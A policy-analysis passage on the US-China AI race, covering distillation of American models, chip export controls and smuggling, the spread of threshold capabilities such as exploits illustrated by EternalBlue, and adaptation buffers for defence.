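American and Chinese sources also disagree about why Chinese models have narrowed the gap. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, alongside progress in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. At a meeting in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against theft of intellectual property but made no firm commitments.

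Z.ai's history supports the view that Chinese developers have skills of their own. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) points out that the company's GLM series is one of the industry's longest-running. The first model came out in March 2021 and a much larger one in August 2022, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Z.ai's founders came from Tsinghua University, where a research group published the early models openly.

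*GLM-5.3* (noze, 2026) reports that Z.ai attributes every improvement in GLM-5.3 to post-training, since it kept the pre-trained model from GLM-5.2. The improvements could reflect skill, but they could also come from using another model's answers, which is easiest to do during post-training.

A better test is what happens when American companies make distillation harder. According to The Business Times, Z.ai had planned to release its next large model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but fell behind schedule. One person familiar with the matter said that better safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. If so, the company depended on American models to some extent. But that same month Z.ai released GLM-5.4, with a new design that it says lets a model of 750 billion weights match others three or four times as large. One anonymous account of a delay isn't conclusive, but it suggests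 that losing access to American models slows Z.ai without stopping it.

Much distillation is ordinary and legal. In July 2026 a large group of companies signed Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, urging politicians not to confuse legitimate techniques with misappropriation. They described distillation as a widely used way to improve and test models, in a long tradition of building on existing technology. They also accepted that unlawful extraction from closed models was a legitimate concern, and wanted targeted legal and commercial measures against it. Meta, Nvidia and Google signed, as did OpenAI, whose terms restrict using its models' outputs to develop competing models. Anthropic is not listed as a signatory.

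The letter defends distillation but doesn't address how much Chinese companies gained from it. It does suggest that broad restrictions would do harm, because they would also affect American developers that distil models with permission.

### What distillation can pass on

Distillation works best for skills that show in a model's answers. AsiaOne describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in which researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model. They had another OpenAI model translate the answers, which produced 10,750 training examples in two languages, and used these to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. A former Alibaba engineer said distillation appeals to companies with few chips because they can pay for one expensive answer and reuse it repeatedly.

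In that project, Alibaba had already done the pre-training, which a stronger model's answers can't replace. Those answers also don't include the leader's code, failed experiments or unreleased models.

A model trained on another model's answers also misses skills that those answers don't show. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's weakness at hacking. That is plausible because safeguards in the public versions of American models block some hacking requests, so a copier could collect fewer useful answers. But Moonshot may also have put less work into hacking than into coding.

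A student model distilled from several teachers can outperform each of them overall. Suppose one teacher scores 90 in coding and 60 in mathematics, and another scores 60 in coding and 90 in mathematics. Both average 75. A student that reaches 90 per cent of the better teacher's score in each subject gets 81 in both, so its average is higher than either teacher's, but it still trails the better teacher in each subject. To lead in a subject, it needs something beyond what the teachers supplied, such as training on problems with checkable answers or a better method of its own.

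The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for others' breakthroughs. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide Chinese capabilities into those developed at home and those derived from the United States, including through distillation, smuggled chips and espionage. They ask how the gap would change if American developers slowed down. A rival that could only copy would catch up and then stop, while one with strong research of its own would overtake them. China's developers are probably somewhere between these extremes, but the lag alone isn't enough to determine where, because either kind of rival could be six months behind today.

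### Whether the lag changed as progress sped up

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the leading AI models began improving nearly twice as fast in April 2024. Their followers must have sped up too. If the followers had kept to the old pace of perhaps 7 points a year while the leaders advanced at 14, the gap would have widened by about 7 points every year. Instead, the American lead over China was about 3 points in January 2025, 9 in November 2025 and 5 in July 2026, when K3 came out.

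The lag in months has not clearly grown or shrunk. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trailed the leading models by an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025, and by four months in early 2026. On AISI's hacking tests, the lag fell from 6–10 months to 4–7 months. K3 may have reduced the overall lag, but a single release is weak evidence of a lasting change, since the gap has narrowed and widened again before.

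The simple formula for a continuing leak predicts a steady lag in months, but the followers would also have kept up if they had worked out new methods, such as reasoning models, themselves. In either case, doubling the frontier's pace gave the leaders little or no extra time before others could match their capabilities.

Each month of lead now represents a larger difference in ability. Mowshowitz writes that K3's lag is fewer months than before, "but the months are denser now". But a rival that needs only the abilities of last winter's leading models still reaches them in four to eight months.

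## Export controls: a fixed lead or the largest possible lead

A rival can match a new AI model within months, but it also needs chips, and very few companies can make the best ones. The United States has tried two policies on selling chip technology to China. One is a sliding scale, which applies the strategy of innovating faster to trade rules by having American companies sell older generations while staying a set number of generations ahead. The other, announced in 2022, is to make the lead as large as possible, even if that means refusing to sell older technology.

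### What a lead of two generations is worth

If each generation of chips is twice as fast as the last, a buyer limited to chips two generations old gets a quarter of the performance per chip. That may be a serious handicap in a missile, which has room for only a few chips. But an AI developer can link thousands of chips, so four old chips do roughly the work of one new one, though they use more electricity and lose time passing data to each other. A sliding scale therefore does little to hold back an AI developer unless the seller also limits how many chips it can buy.

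Faster progress widens the capability gap with a rival who relies on a spy. Under a sliding scale that keeps the buyer two generations behind, faster progress shortens the buyer's wait instead. The buyer gets today's best chip in four years if a new generation comes out every two years, but in only two years if one comes out every year. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, announced in 2024 that it would move from a two-year cycle to a one-year cycle.

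Selling old technology while developing better technology suited Cold War strategy. The National Academies' *Beyond "Fortress America"* traces American export controls to a "run faster" strategy, in which the United States countered the Soviet Union's larger forces with better weapons.

### China's chip industry under the sliding scale

GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), a report by the agency that audits the US government for Congress, examines how the sliding scale worked in China. US officials who licensed exports of chipmaking equipment aimed to keep China at least two generations, or about three to four years, behind the world's best factories. GAO found that the gap had shrunk from between seven and ten years in 1986 to two years or less.

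GAO measured progress by feature size, the size of a chip's components in microns (thousandths of a millimetre). Each generation reduces it to about 70 per cent of the previous figure, so the gap in generations is:

generations behind = ln(Chinese feature size ÷ US feature size) ÷ ln(1 ÷ 0.7)

| Year | China (microns) | United States (microns) | Generations behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 5 | 1 | 4.5 |
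| Mid-1990s | 3 | 0.35 | 6.0 |
| 1997 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 3.3 |
| 1999 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 1.9 |
| About 2001 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.9 |

By this measure China fell further behind until the mid-1990s, then made up five generations in six or seven years, even though American chipmakers had not slowed down. GAO attributed China's progress to European, Japanese and American chipmakers, which had built factories there alone or with Chinese partners. Bucy's task force had warned in 1976 that joint ventures and ready-made factories were among the most effective ways to pass on know-how.

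The episode is a poor test of a strict sliding scale, because officials barely enforced one. They approved most applications to export chipmaking equipment and materials to China. The Departments of Commerce, Defense and State denied that a two-generation lead was their goal, although a senior Commerce official had described the practice to GAO in 2001 and confirmed it the next year. Since 1987, the government had not completed a study of what equipment China could buy elsewhere. Of the 33 countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates such controls, only the United States was concerned about these purchases, so a Japanese or European company might sell China a machine that an American company couldn't.

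The gap later widened again. Taiwan's TSMC began mass-producing 28-nanometre chips in 2011, and China's SMIC followed about four years later, well before the controls of 2022. Chipmaking had become harder. How well a country can hold a fixed lead therefore depends on the technology as well as export controls.

While China was catching up, a Defense Science Board task force (1999) concluded that globalisation would make military technology even harder to protect. By then, commercial companies developed much of what went into modern weapons and sold it around the world. The task force expected America's future advantage to come more from combining components into better systems than from having better components. It also wanted a permanent group to decide which military capabilities were essential and how to preserve them.

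This advice resembles outpacing, but the task force said the Pentagon was badly placed to follow it, because its research spending had fallen by a quarter since the late 1980s and a new weapon took about 18 years to develop. The task force also worried about "good enough" weapons, such as North Korea's missiles, which can be dangerous without matching American ones.

### Taiwan's rule for its own factories

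Taiwan applies a sliding scale to factories. TSMC sells its most advanced chips to customers abroad, but the government expects it to keep its newest manufacturing processes at home. In 2025 officials said that TSMC's foreign factories would have to stay two generations behind those in Taiwan, up from one. The company's factory in Nanjing, China, followed a similar pattern, opening in 2018 with a 16-nanometre process when TSMC was starting to make 7-nanometre chips in Taiwan.

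TSMC has kept its lead under these rules. It runs its foreign factories itself, so it can keep much of the know-how inside the company, whereas a Chinese chipmaker that buys American machines learns to operate them. But rules about factories don't stop people from changing jobs. Liang Mong-song, the former TSMC researcher whom a court barred from Samsung until the end of 2015, joined SMIC in 2017. SMIC was making 14-nanometre chips two years later and 7-nanometre chips by 2022, about four years after TSMC. Its engineers may have managed this without him, but he brought experience he had gained in Taiwan.

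### Sullivan's change of policy

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, rejected the sliding scale, under which the United States had thought it enough to stay a couple of generations ahead, in a September 2022 speech (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, 2022). He said the country now had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips because so many other technologies depend on them. He also said the controls on Russia had forced its military to use chips from dishwashers, and concluded that export controls could weaken an adversary as well as preserve a lead.

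Kevin Wolf, a former export-control official, called the speech "transformational" in ChinaTalk's *New Chip Export Controls Explained*. The new controls followed within a month. CNAS's *The Illusion of Controls* (2023) says they were meant to freeze China's advanced chip production and supercomputing. If a freeze worked perfectly, any later progress by the leader would add to its lead, whereas a sliding scale lets the buyer advance whenever the seller does.

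Sullivan still wanted the United States to go faster. In the same speech he praised a new law that provided $52 billion for American chip manufacturing and research, and proposed making it easier for foreign scientists to immigrate. He also wanted the strictest controls to cover only a few technologies. In October 2024, according to Medill on the Hill's *Sullivan reiterates de-risking instead of decoupling Chinese trade, underscores export controls* (2024), he said it would be a mistake to return to the Cold War, when rivals hardly traded.

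### The chip rules from 2022 to 2026

| Date | US decision on chips for China |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restrict advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them |
| October 2023 | Extend the limits to chips that Nvidia had redesigned to comply |
| December 2024 | Restrict the fast memory that AI chips need |
| January 2025 | Require chip factories to check more carefully who their customers are |
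| April 2025 | Require a licence for Nvidia's H20 |
| July and August 2025 | Allow H20 sales in return for 15 per cent of the revenue |
| January 2026 | Consider sales of the more powerful H200 case by case |
| November 2026 | Restrict the renting of chips to Chinese companies abroad |

The first rule left a gap because it covered only chips that were both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded by selling China the H800, which was just as fast at most AI calculations but exchanged data more slowly. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces the export rules, closed the gap a year after the first rule with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

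Part of the sliding scale remained even in the strict years. The December 2024 rule allowed limited exports to less advanced Chinese factories, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. Nvidia designed the H20 to stay within the 2023 limits. The chip calculated much more slowly than Nvidia's best chips but had plenty of fast memory, which made it useful for running trained models.

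The Trump administration stopped H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again that summer. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the decision much as a supporter of a sliding scale would. He told CNBC that the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and that he wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology.

In December 2025 President Trump went further and said he would allow sales of the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's processing performance. Nvidia was already selling a newer generation, Blackwell, and planned to start selling the next one, Rubin, in 2026, which would put the H200 two generations behind.

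The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets the conditions for H200 sales to China. The exporter must certify that the sales will not delay chips for American customers, and an independent American laboratory must test each shipment. China may receive no more than half as many H200s as American customers have. This cap partly prevents developers from making up for older chips by buying more of them. The government also charges a 25 per cent duty on the chips when they pass through the United States from Taiwan.

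Few H200s reached Chinese developers, partly because the Chinese government restricted imports to reduce the country's dependence on American technology. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips in the quarter that ended on 25 October and then stopped shipping them. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, while several large Chinese internet companies had received only about 10,000 each.

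### Rented and smuggled chips

A Chinese developer that can't import a chip may be able to rent one in another country. In his opening statement at a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December 2026, chairman Tim Scott mentioned reports that Chinese developers were using advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand over the internet (*Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, Hendrix, 2026).

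A November 2026 rule addresses such rentals. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters need a licence to supply chips to a data centre if they know it will provide significant computing power to Chinese companies, even outside China. The threshold is 12 million units of processing performance, or roughly 760 H200 chips at about 15,800 units each. Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned customers.

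The same rule formally withdraws most of a Biden-era plan for worldwide licensing, including a control on exporting the weights of some AI models. The Trump administration had said in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the plan, so the change has little immediate effect. But US export policy now relies more heavily on chip controls, because the rules no longer have a category for weights.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified at the December hearing and told Scott, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (quoted in Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). It was the first time he had acknowledged smuggling to China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Huang said Nvidia had obeyed the export rules and had never knowingly diverted chips.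 He blamed a supply chain too complicated for the company to follow, in which the chips reached China through "our customers' customers' customer".

Senators asked about Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, draws on reporting by the New York Times to describe its rise:

- In October 2023 the United States blocked chip sales to companies with headquarters in China, wherever they operated.
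- Three weeks later, Megaspeed's ownership passed to a new company in Singapore. Within four days Nvidia had certified Megaspeed as a cloud provider, although it had no customers and very little money.
- Alibaba agreed to become a major customer. Megaspeed then raised billions of dollars and bought chips without a licence, since on paper it was Singaporean.
- In June 2025 Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on a list of companies it would not sell to, but other Nvidia customers kept supplying it.

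Huang told the senators that Nvidia had tried to inspect Megaspeed's chips, many of which sat in boxes for weeks or months, and got the impression that Megaspeed "didn't want us to look at all the boxes". AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports him saying that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips to China but was still investigating. The Justice Department is also investigating.

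Huang did not tell the senators how many chips had reached China, which McGuire considers the most important question. CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is so wide that nobody can say with confidence how well the controls have worked.

Congress may tighten the rules further. McGuire expects it to pass three measures by the end of the year, including the AI Overwatch Act, which would keep Nvidia's Blackwell chips out of China for at least 18 months. Another bill, the MATCH Act, would ban sales to China of an important type of machine for printing chip patterns. McGuire also points out that Chinese companies can still buy AI chips inside the United States without a licence. Mollman and Feldman (2026) report in *Jensen Huang hearing* that the Senate committee has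 authorised a subpoena for Lutnick if he doesn't testify voluntarily on 17 December.

### The case for selling

Supporters of sales to China argue that the revenue pays for the research that keeps American companies ahead. This argument is weak for Nvidia. In the financial year that ended in January 2025, Nvidia earned $17.1 billion, or 13 per cent of its revenue, in China and Hong Kong, and spent $12.9 billion on research. Its research budget had grown by about three-quarters in two years, even as the government tightened the controls. By the autumn of 2026, Nvidia hardly needed the Chinese market to pay for research. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) reports quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, and Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China made up about 2 per cent of that total.

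The argument is stronger for the companies that make chipmaking equipment. Applied Materials, one of the largest, earned 37 per cent of its revenue in China in its 2024 financial year. A company that lost a third of its sales might well have to cut research, and American chipmakers would wait longer for better machines. But China also needs this equipment to make its own chips, so the sales that contribute most to American research may also be the ones that most help Chinese factories.

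A second argument is that customers who use American chips stay dependent on them, because developers write their software for Nvidia's chips and switching suppliers takes time and money. Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, said H200 sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem".

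There is some evidence of such dependence. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train a model on chips from the Chinese company Huawei, run into technical problems and gone back to Nvidia's for training. But selling chips to China can't keep it dependent if Beijing, which can also see the danger of dependence, turns them away. Roy (2026) reports in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* that when Washington offered the H200, the White House adviser David Sacks said China was "rejecting" it.

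The remaining argument is that denying chips to China helps its own chipmakers. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* describes the case critics made in 2022. Chinese chip designers had too few customers to catch up with Nvidia, and couldn't attract enough until they did. By removing Nvidia from the market, the controls would give them the sales they needed to improve.

Chinese production has grown since then, as we would expect if this argument is right. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. A few months later, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its main AI chip, the 910C, in 2026. But each 910C has about four-fifths of an H200's processing performance, so 600,000 of them would still provide less computing power than the H200s waiting in Hong Kong.

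Huawei's output is also an unreliable measure of what Chinese factories can do. In 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a component made by TSMC, which was not supposed to supply Huawei. In late 2025 the same firm judged that SMIC's most advanced process still fell short of the 5-nanometre process TSMC had introduced in 2020. The manufacturing gap was therefore at least five years, compared with two years or less in GAO's report.

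Beijing wanted its own chip industry long before the AI export controls. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*, China adopted a plan in 2014 to lead the world in every part of chipmaking by 2030. GAO had already described the industry as a Chinese national priority in 2002. The controls probably made Chinese companies more willing to buy domestic chips, but selling them American chips would not have persuaded the government to give up its plan.

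### The case for denying

Supporters of denial argue that computing power limits what a rival can do with a stolen model or method. Chinese developers have said that they are short of computing power. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the bans on advanced chips were the company's problem and that money never had been. In its late 2025 technical report on V3.2, DeepSeek acknowledged that the model had less world knowledge than the leading closed models because it was trained with less computing power.

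In January 2026 Justin Lin, who then led development of Alibaba's Qwen models, said American companies could devote enormous computing power to research on the next generation of models, while Alibaba used most of its own just to serve customers. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic in the next three to five years at 20 per cent or less. Developers have some reason to blame a shortage of computing power for their weaknesses, but they also want to impress customers and investors, who would rather hear that there is no shortage.

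The lag between American and Chinese models is weaker evidence for denying China chips, because it hasn't clearly grown as the controls have tightened. China may be making up for its lack of chips with clever engineering and distillation. Another possible explanation is that Chinese developers have never been fully denied chips, since they have had H800s, H20s, rented computers and smuggled chips. CNAS's middle estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips in 2024 is not far below Kessler's upper estimate of Huawei's total output in 2025. The lag might also have shrunk without controls, so a steady lag doesn't prove that they failed.

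A shortage of chips in late 2026 is also harder to blame on Washington alone, because Beijing kept out chips that the United States had licensed while Chinese companies faced growing demand for computing power. The Chinese government accepted slower progress in AI for a time to build up its chip industry, which only makes sense if it expects the competition to last for years.

### Whether outpacing in models depends on chip controls

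American developers were ahead before chip controls could have had much effect, so the controls did not create their lead. The controls matter more after a theft, because a rival with fewer chips improves the stolen model more slowly.

Suppose the leader has the equivalent of 4 million H200s and advances 14 points a year on the Epoch index, and that research speed is proportional to the number of chips. The table shows how long the leader would need to rebuild a 10-point lead after its best model is stolen.

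| Rival's chips | Rival's progress (points a year) | Time to rebuild a 10-point lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 3.5 | 11 months |
| 1.6 million | 5.6 | 14 months |
| 3 million | 10.5 | 34 months |
| 4 million | 14 | Never |

Selling the rival 600,000 chips delays the recovery by about three months, but the delay grows quickly as the rival's total approaches the leader's. A government could therefore allow modest sales without much delay, but would still have good reason to cap them. The 50 per cent limit in the H200 rule is such a cap, although it applies to each type of chip separately and does not count the chips China makes, rents or smuggles.

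To make up for the sale of 600,000 chips, the leader would have to advance at 16.1 points a year, or 15 per cent faster. The money from the sale would go to Nvidia rather than to the company that lost its model. Nvidia might use it to design better chips, but it would sell those to every AI developer. Under a sliding scale, the rival would get them too after two generations. Faster progress in chips therefore doesn't automatically help a developer outpace its rivals in models.

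If the rival is short of chips, the leader can recover from a theft by continuing its research, but if the rival has almost as many chips, the leader needs better methods, which may also leak. Outpacing a capable state in AI therefore depends largely on export controls or some other limit on the rival's chip supply, such as the one Beijing has partly imposed on itself.

Even very strict controls would not stop a thief who needs only a few chips, such as a spy agency that wants to use a stolen model against a few targets. A model with 2.8 trillion weights, the size of Kimi K3, takes up about 1.4 terabytes when compressed to half a byte per weight. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so 16 of them could hold the model with room to spare. That many chips fit in two ordinary servers, which could be carried in a van.

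## Old capabilities that stay dangerous

A spy agency with two servers in a van could use a stolen model against its targets however far ahead the model's owner had moved. This is a problem for the argument for outpacing, which assumes that security depends on relative position. Being ahead matters when a better system cancels out an older one, but it matters much less for a threshold capability, an ability that does harm once someone has it.

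Suppose the leader's best system has capability L, the rival's has capability R, and a harmful task requires capability K. If the rival wants to beat the leader, its chances depend on L − R, and the leader can reduce them by advancing. If the rival only wants to carry out the task, it can do so once:

R ≥ K

This condition doesn't depend on the leader's capability. If a task requires 150 points on the Epoch index, a rival at 152 can do it whether the leader is at 160 or 200. The leader's progress helps only if someone uses it to raise K by making the task harder, for example by repairing the software the rival wants to break into.

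### Trading models, fighters, exploits and pathogens

If two firms' trading models spot the same mispriced share, the firm whose order arrives first takes the profit. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives automated trading as an example of competition in which even a marginal advantage can bring large rewards. A stolen trading model therefore loses most of its value once the firm it was stolen from has a better one, at least in markets where that firm trades.

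A copy of an older fighter aircraft will probably lose to the newer aircraft of the country that designed it, but it is as dangerous as ever to the copying country's neighbours if they have no modern air force. The designer's progress protects those neighbours only if the designer sends or sells them something better.

An exploit is a program or technique that uses a flaw in software to break into a computer. Even if its original owner develops a better exploit, the old one still works on every computer where nobody has repaired the flaw.

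The ability to help make a pathogen is the clearest example of a threshold capability. The pathogen is no weaker if the leader has a better model, and nobody can make a whole population immune overnight.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner similarly distinguishes policies aimed at the most advanced systems from those aimed at a fixed level of capability. She puts bioweapons and attacks on critical infrastructure in the second group.

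### EternalBlue

The NSA developed EternalBlue, an exploit for a flaw in Microsoft Windows. The agency used it for more than five years and told Microsoft about the flaw only after learning that a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had probably stolen the exploit.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2016 | A Chinese hacking group starts using the exploit, according to later reports |
| 14 March 2017 | Microsoft releases a fix for the versions of Windows it still supports |
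| 14 April 2017 | The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue |
| 12 May 2017 | WannaCry spreads around the world |
| 13 May 2017 | Microsoft releases fixes for older versions, including Windows XP |
| 27 June 2017 | NotPetya spreads from Ukraine |

WannaCry was ransomware, which locks a computer's files and demands payment. It affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), a report on the damage to England's National Health Service (NHS). At least 80 of the 236 NHS trusts, which run hospitals and other services, suffered disruption, and they cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. Five hospitals had to send emergency patients elsewhere. On the evening of the attack, a security researcher activated a "kill switch" that stopped WannaCry from locking more machines. Fortune's *White House Says North Korea Is 'Directly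 Responsible'* (2017) reported that the US government had blamed North Korea and said the attack had cost billions.

Microsoft's fix had been available for 59 days when the attack began. The NHS's technology agency had told hospitals in March and April to install it, but couldn't force them to, and the health department had no formal way to check whether they had. The agency had inspected the security of 88 trusts before the attack, and none had passed. Most of the infected machines ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, so their owners could have installed the fix for free.

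NotPetya looked like ransomware too, but its makers kept no record of the codes needed to unlock the files, so paying could not recover them. The White House attributed it to the Russian military and called it the most destructive and costly cyberattack in history. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) describes how it entered through accounting software that Ukrainian companies used for their taxes, then reached multinationals through their Ukrainian subsidiaries. NotPetya combined EternalBlue with a tool for stealing passwords. After infecting one unpatched computer, it could use the passwords it found there to spread to patched ones.

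NotPetya cost the drug company Merck about $670 million, FedEx $400 million and the shipping company Maersk $300 million. Maersk had to reinstall 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers in ten days. Crosignani and colleagues identified eight large listed companies that NotPetya hit directly, with reported losses totalling about $1.8 billion. They estimated that those companies' customers lost another $7.3 billion, and that customers with few other suppliers lost the most. These figures exclude Ukrainian companies, although the security firm ESET estimated that 80 per cent of the damage was in Ukraine, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018).

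A more advanced NSA exploit would not have helped any of these victims. Losing its monopoly on EternalBlue hurt the NSA far less than the attacks hurt hospitals and companies, which had no say in how the agency guarded its tools. The case also gives less reason to hope that a capable thief will keep a dangerous tool to itself, since the Shadow Brokers published the stolen tools after failing to find a buyer.

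The NSA's warning still gave Microsoft time to release the fix a month before the exploit became public, and everyone who installed it closed the flaw that WannaCry used to spread. But an attacker needs only the computers without it. If the owners of 99 per cent of a billion computers install a fix, ten million are still vulnerable.

### Why dangerous abilities spread

Abilities also spread without theft, because training a model to a given standard keeps getting cheaper. Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of this. The access effect lets more people afford a given level of performance, and the performance effect lets each of them get more for the same money. Their model has two steps. The money invested, i, buys an amount of compute that depends on the price of hardware, f_h. Algorithms, f_a, then turn that compute into performance, p:

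p = f_a(f_h(i))

The cost of training an AI system to a given level of performance can fall sharply within a few years. Training a program to classify a standard set of pictures with 93 per cent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

By a rough calculation, the cost of training a language model to a given ability might halve every six months. Pilz and colleagues report that the computing power a dollar buys in AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms halved the compute language models needed about every eight months. Over two years, hardware would therefore halve the cost once and algorithms would halve it three times. At that rate, an ability that cost $100 million to train would cost $25 million after one year, about $1.6 million after three and less than $100,000 after five. Real followers can catch up much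 faster, because they have large budgets and can also learn from the leader's outputs.

Those who spend the most on compute also benefit from the falling cost, so they keep reaching new abilities first. Pilz and colleagues expect this to be true of most dangerous abilities, though they note that some specialised scientific models need little compute. The leaders therefore usually get some time to prepare before an ability reaches everyone else. They can lose this advantage if performance approaches a level beyond which improvement makes little practical difference. Smaller developers then catch up, and the leaders may have no better system to defend with.

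This supports part of the argument for outpacing, because a leader can stay ahead even as all its past advances become cheap to copy. But the access effect steadily increases the number of people who can do harm, and staying ahead doesn't reduce that number.

### Adaptation buffers

Toner calls the time between an ability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". During this time, people know what criminals and terrorists will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. She was responding to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who had proposed keeping dangerous models from criminals and terrorists by tracking chips, securing weights and building safeguards into models.

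She doubts that such restrictions can work for long. She argues that nuclear weapons would be much harder to control if the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. AI is closer to this imaginary case than to real nuclear weapons, so restrictions would become more intrusive and less effective each year.

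Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, likewise argue that controlling who has AI gets harder as the number of developers grows, and that such control blocks good uses along with bad ones. They want society to reduce the harm a capability causes at any given level of spread.

Toner still favors delaying the spread of dangerous abilities for a while, since each month of delay adds to the buffer. Forecasting these abilities earlier would also lengthen it, because preparation could begin sooner. Much of the preparation she suggests, such as training power grid operators or stockpiling protective equipment, doesn't involve AI.

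Toner's approach works only if the buffer is long enough. She admits that it might be too short if AI advances very quickly and several new threats arrive at once, or if someone finds a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Advocates of restriction can reply that a single successful attack with a pathogen might kill millions, so a strategy that usually works isn't good enough. Toner answers that long-term restriction would fail too. Her answer is more convincing for software, where models spread within months, than for pathogens, where an attacker also needs materials and equipment that governments can control.

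### Using newer systems to build defences

The best version of the argument for outpacing builds on adaptation buffers. The leader accepts that its older systems will spread and uses its newer ones to make the older ones less dangerous. For example, it might use a new model to find flaws in important software before someone else can find them with a weaker model. Pilz and colleagues add that a leader with far more chips than an attacker can run many more copies of its model, which could help even if the two models are about equally good.

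This works only if the defences are in place before the ability arrives elsewhere. If B is the length of the buffer, counted from when the leader recognises the danger, and d is the time it takes to build and install the defences, the condition is:

d ≤ B

A thief who steals the model itself gains the capability after the leak delay and the absorption delay. Suppose these total six months and the leader takes one month to notice what its model can do, leaving a buffer of five months. If defences take eight months from that point, people are exposed for three. Faster research doesn't lengthen the thief's six months, so it closes the gap only if the newer systems cut the eight months to five. Better security does lengthen the buffer, which makes it more valuable to a leader that relies on out-innovating thieves.

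Faster progress may also give defenders more to do. If a new dangerous ability appears once a year and each takes eight months to defend against, defenders finish one defense before they need the next. If the leader doubles its speed and the abilities appear every six months, defenders have to start on the next defense before finishing the last.

Some of the delay has little to do with AI. A company may not build defences for everyone else unless a government pays for them. Defensive systems may need access to private networks and permission to act on them without waiting for a person. Toner suggests preparing for this by designing security products so that their makers can easily swap in a better AI model.

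In some fields, even a much better model may not be enough to defend against what an attacker can do with an older one. Pilz and colleagues warn that a very capable protein model might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker model. The attacker needs only one agent that works, while a defender may have to invent a treatment, test it and deliver it to everyone at risk.

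### Software defences in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic tried something close to this strategy. It judged Claude Mythos Preview too good at hacking for general release. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations to secure their software. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an analysis published by Anthropic, reports that these organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

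The number of flaws found only partly measures success, because someone still has to write a fix for each one and the people who use the software have to install it. WannaCry did its damage after Microsoft had released a fix, and finding flaws faster doesn't make hospitals update their computers any sooner.

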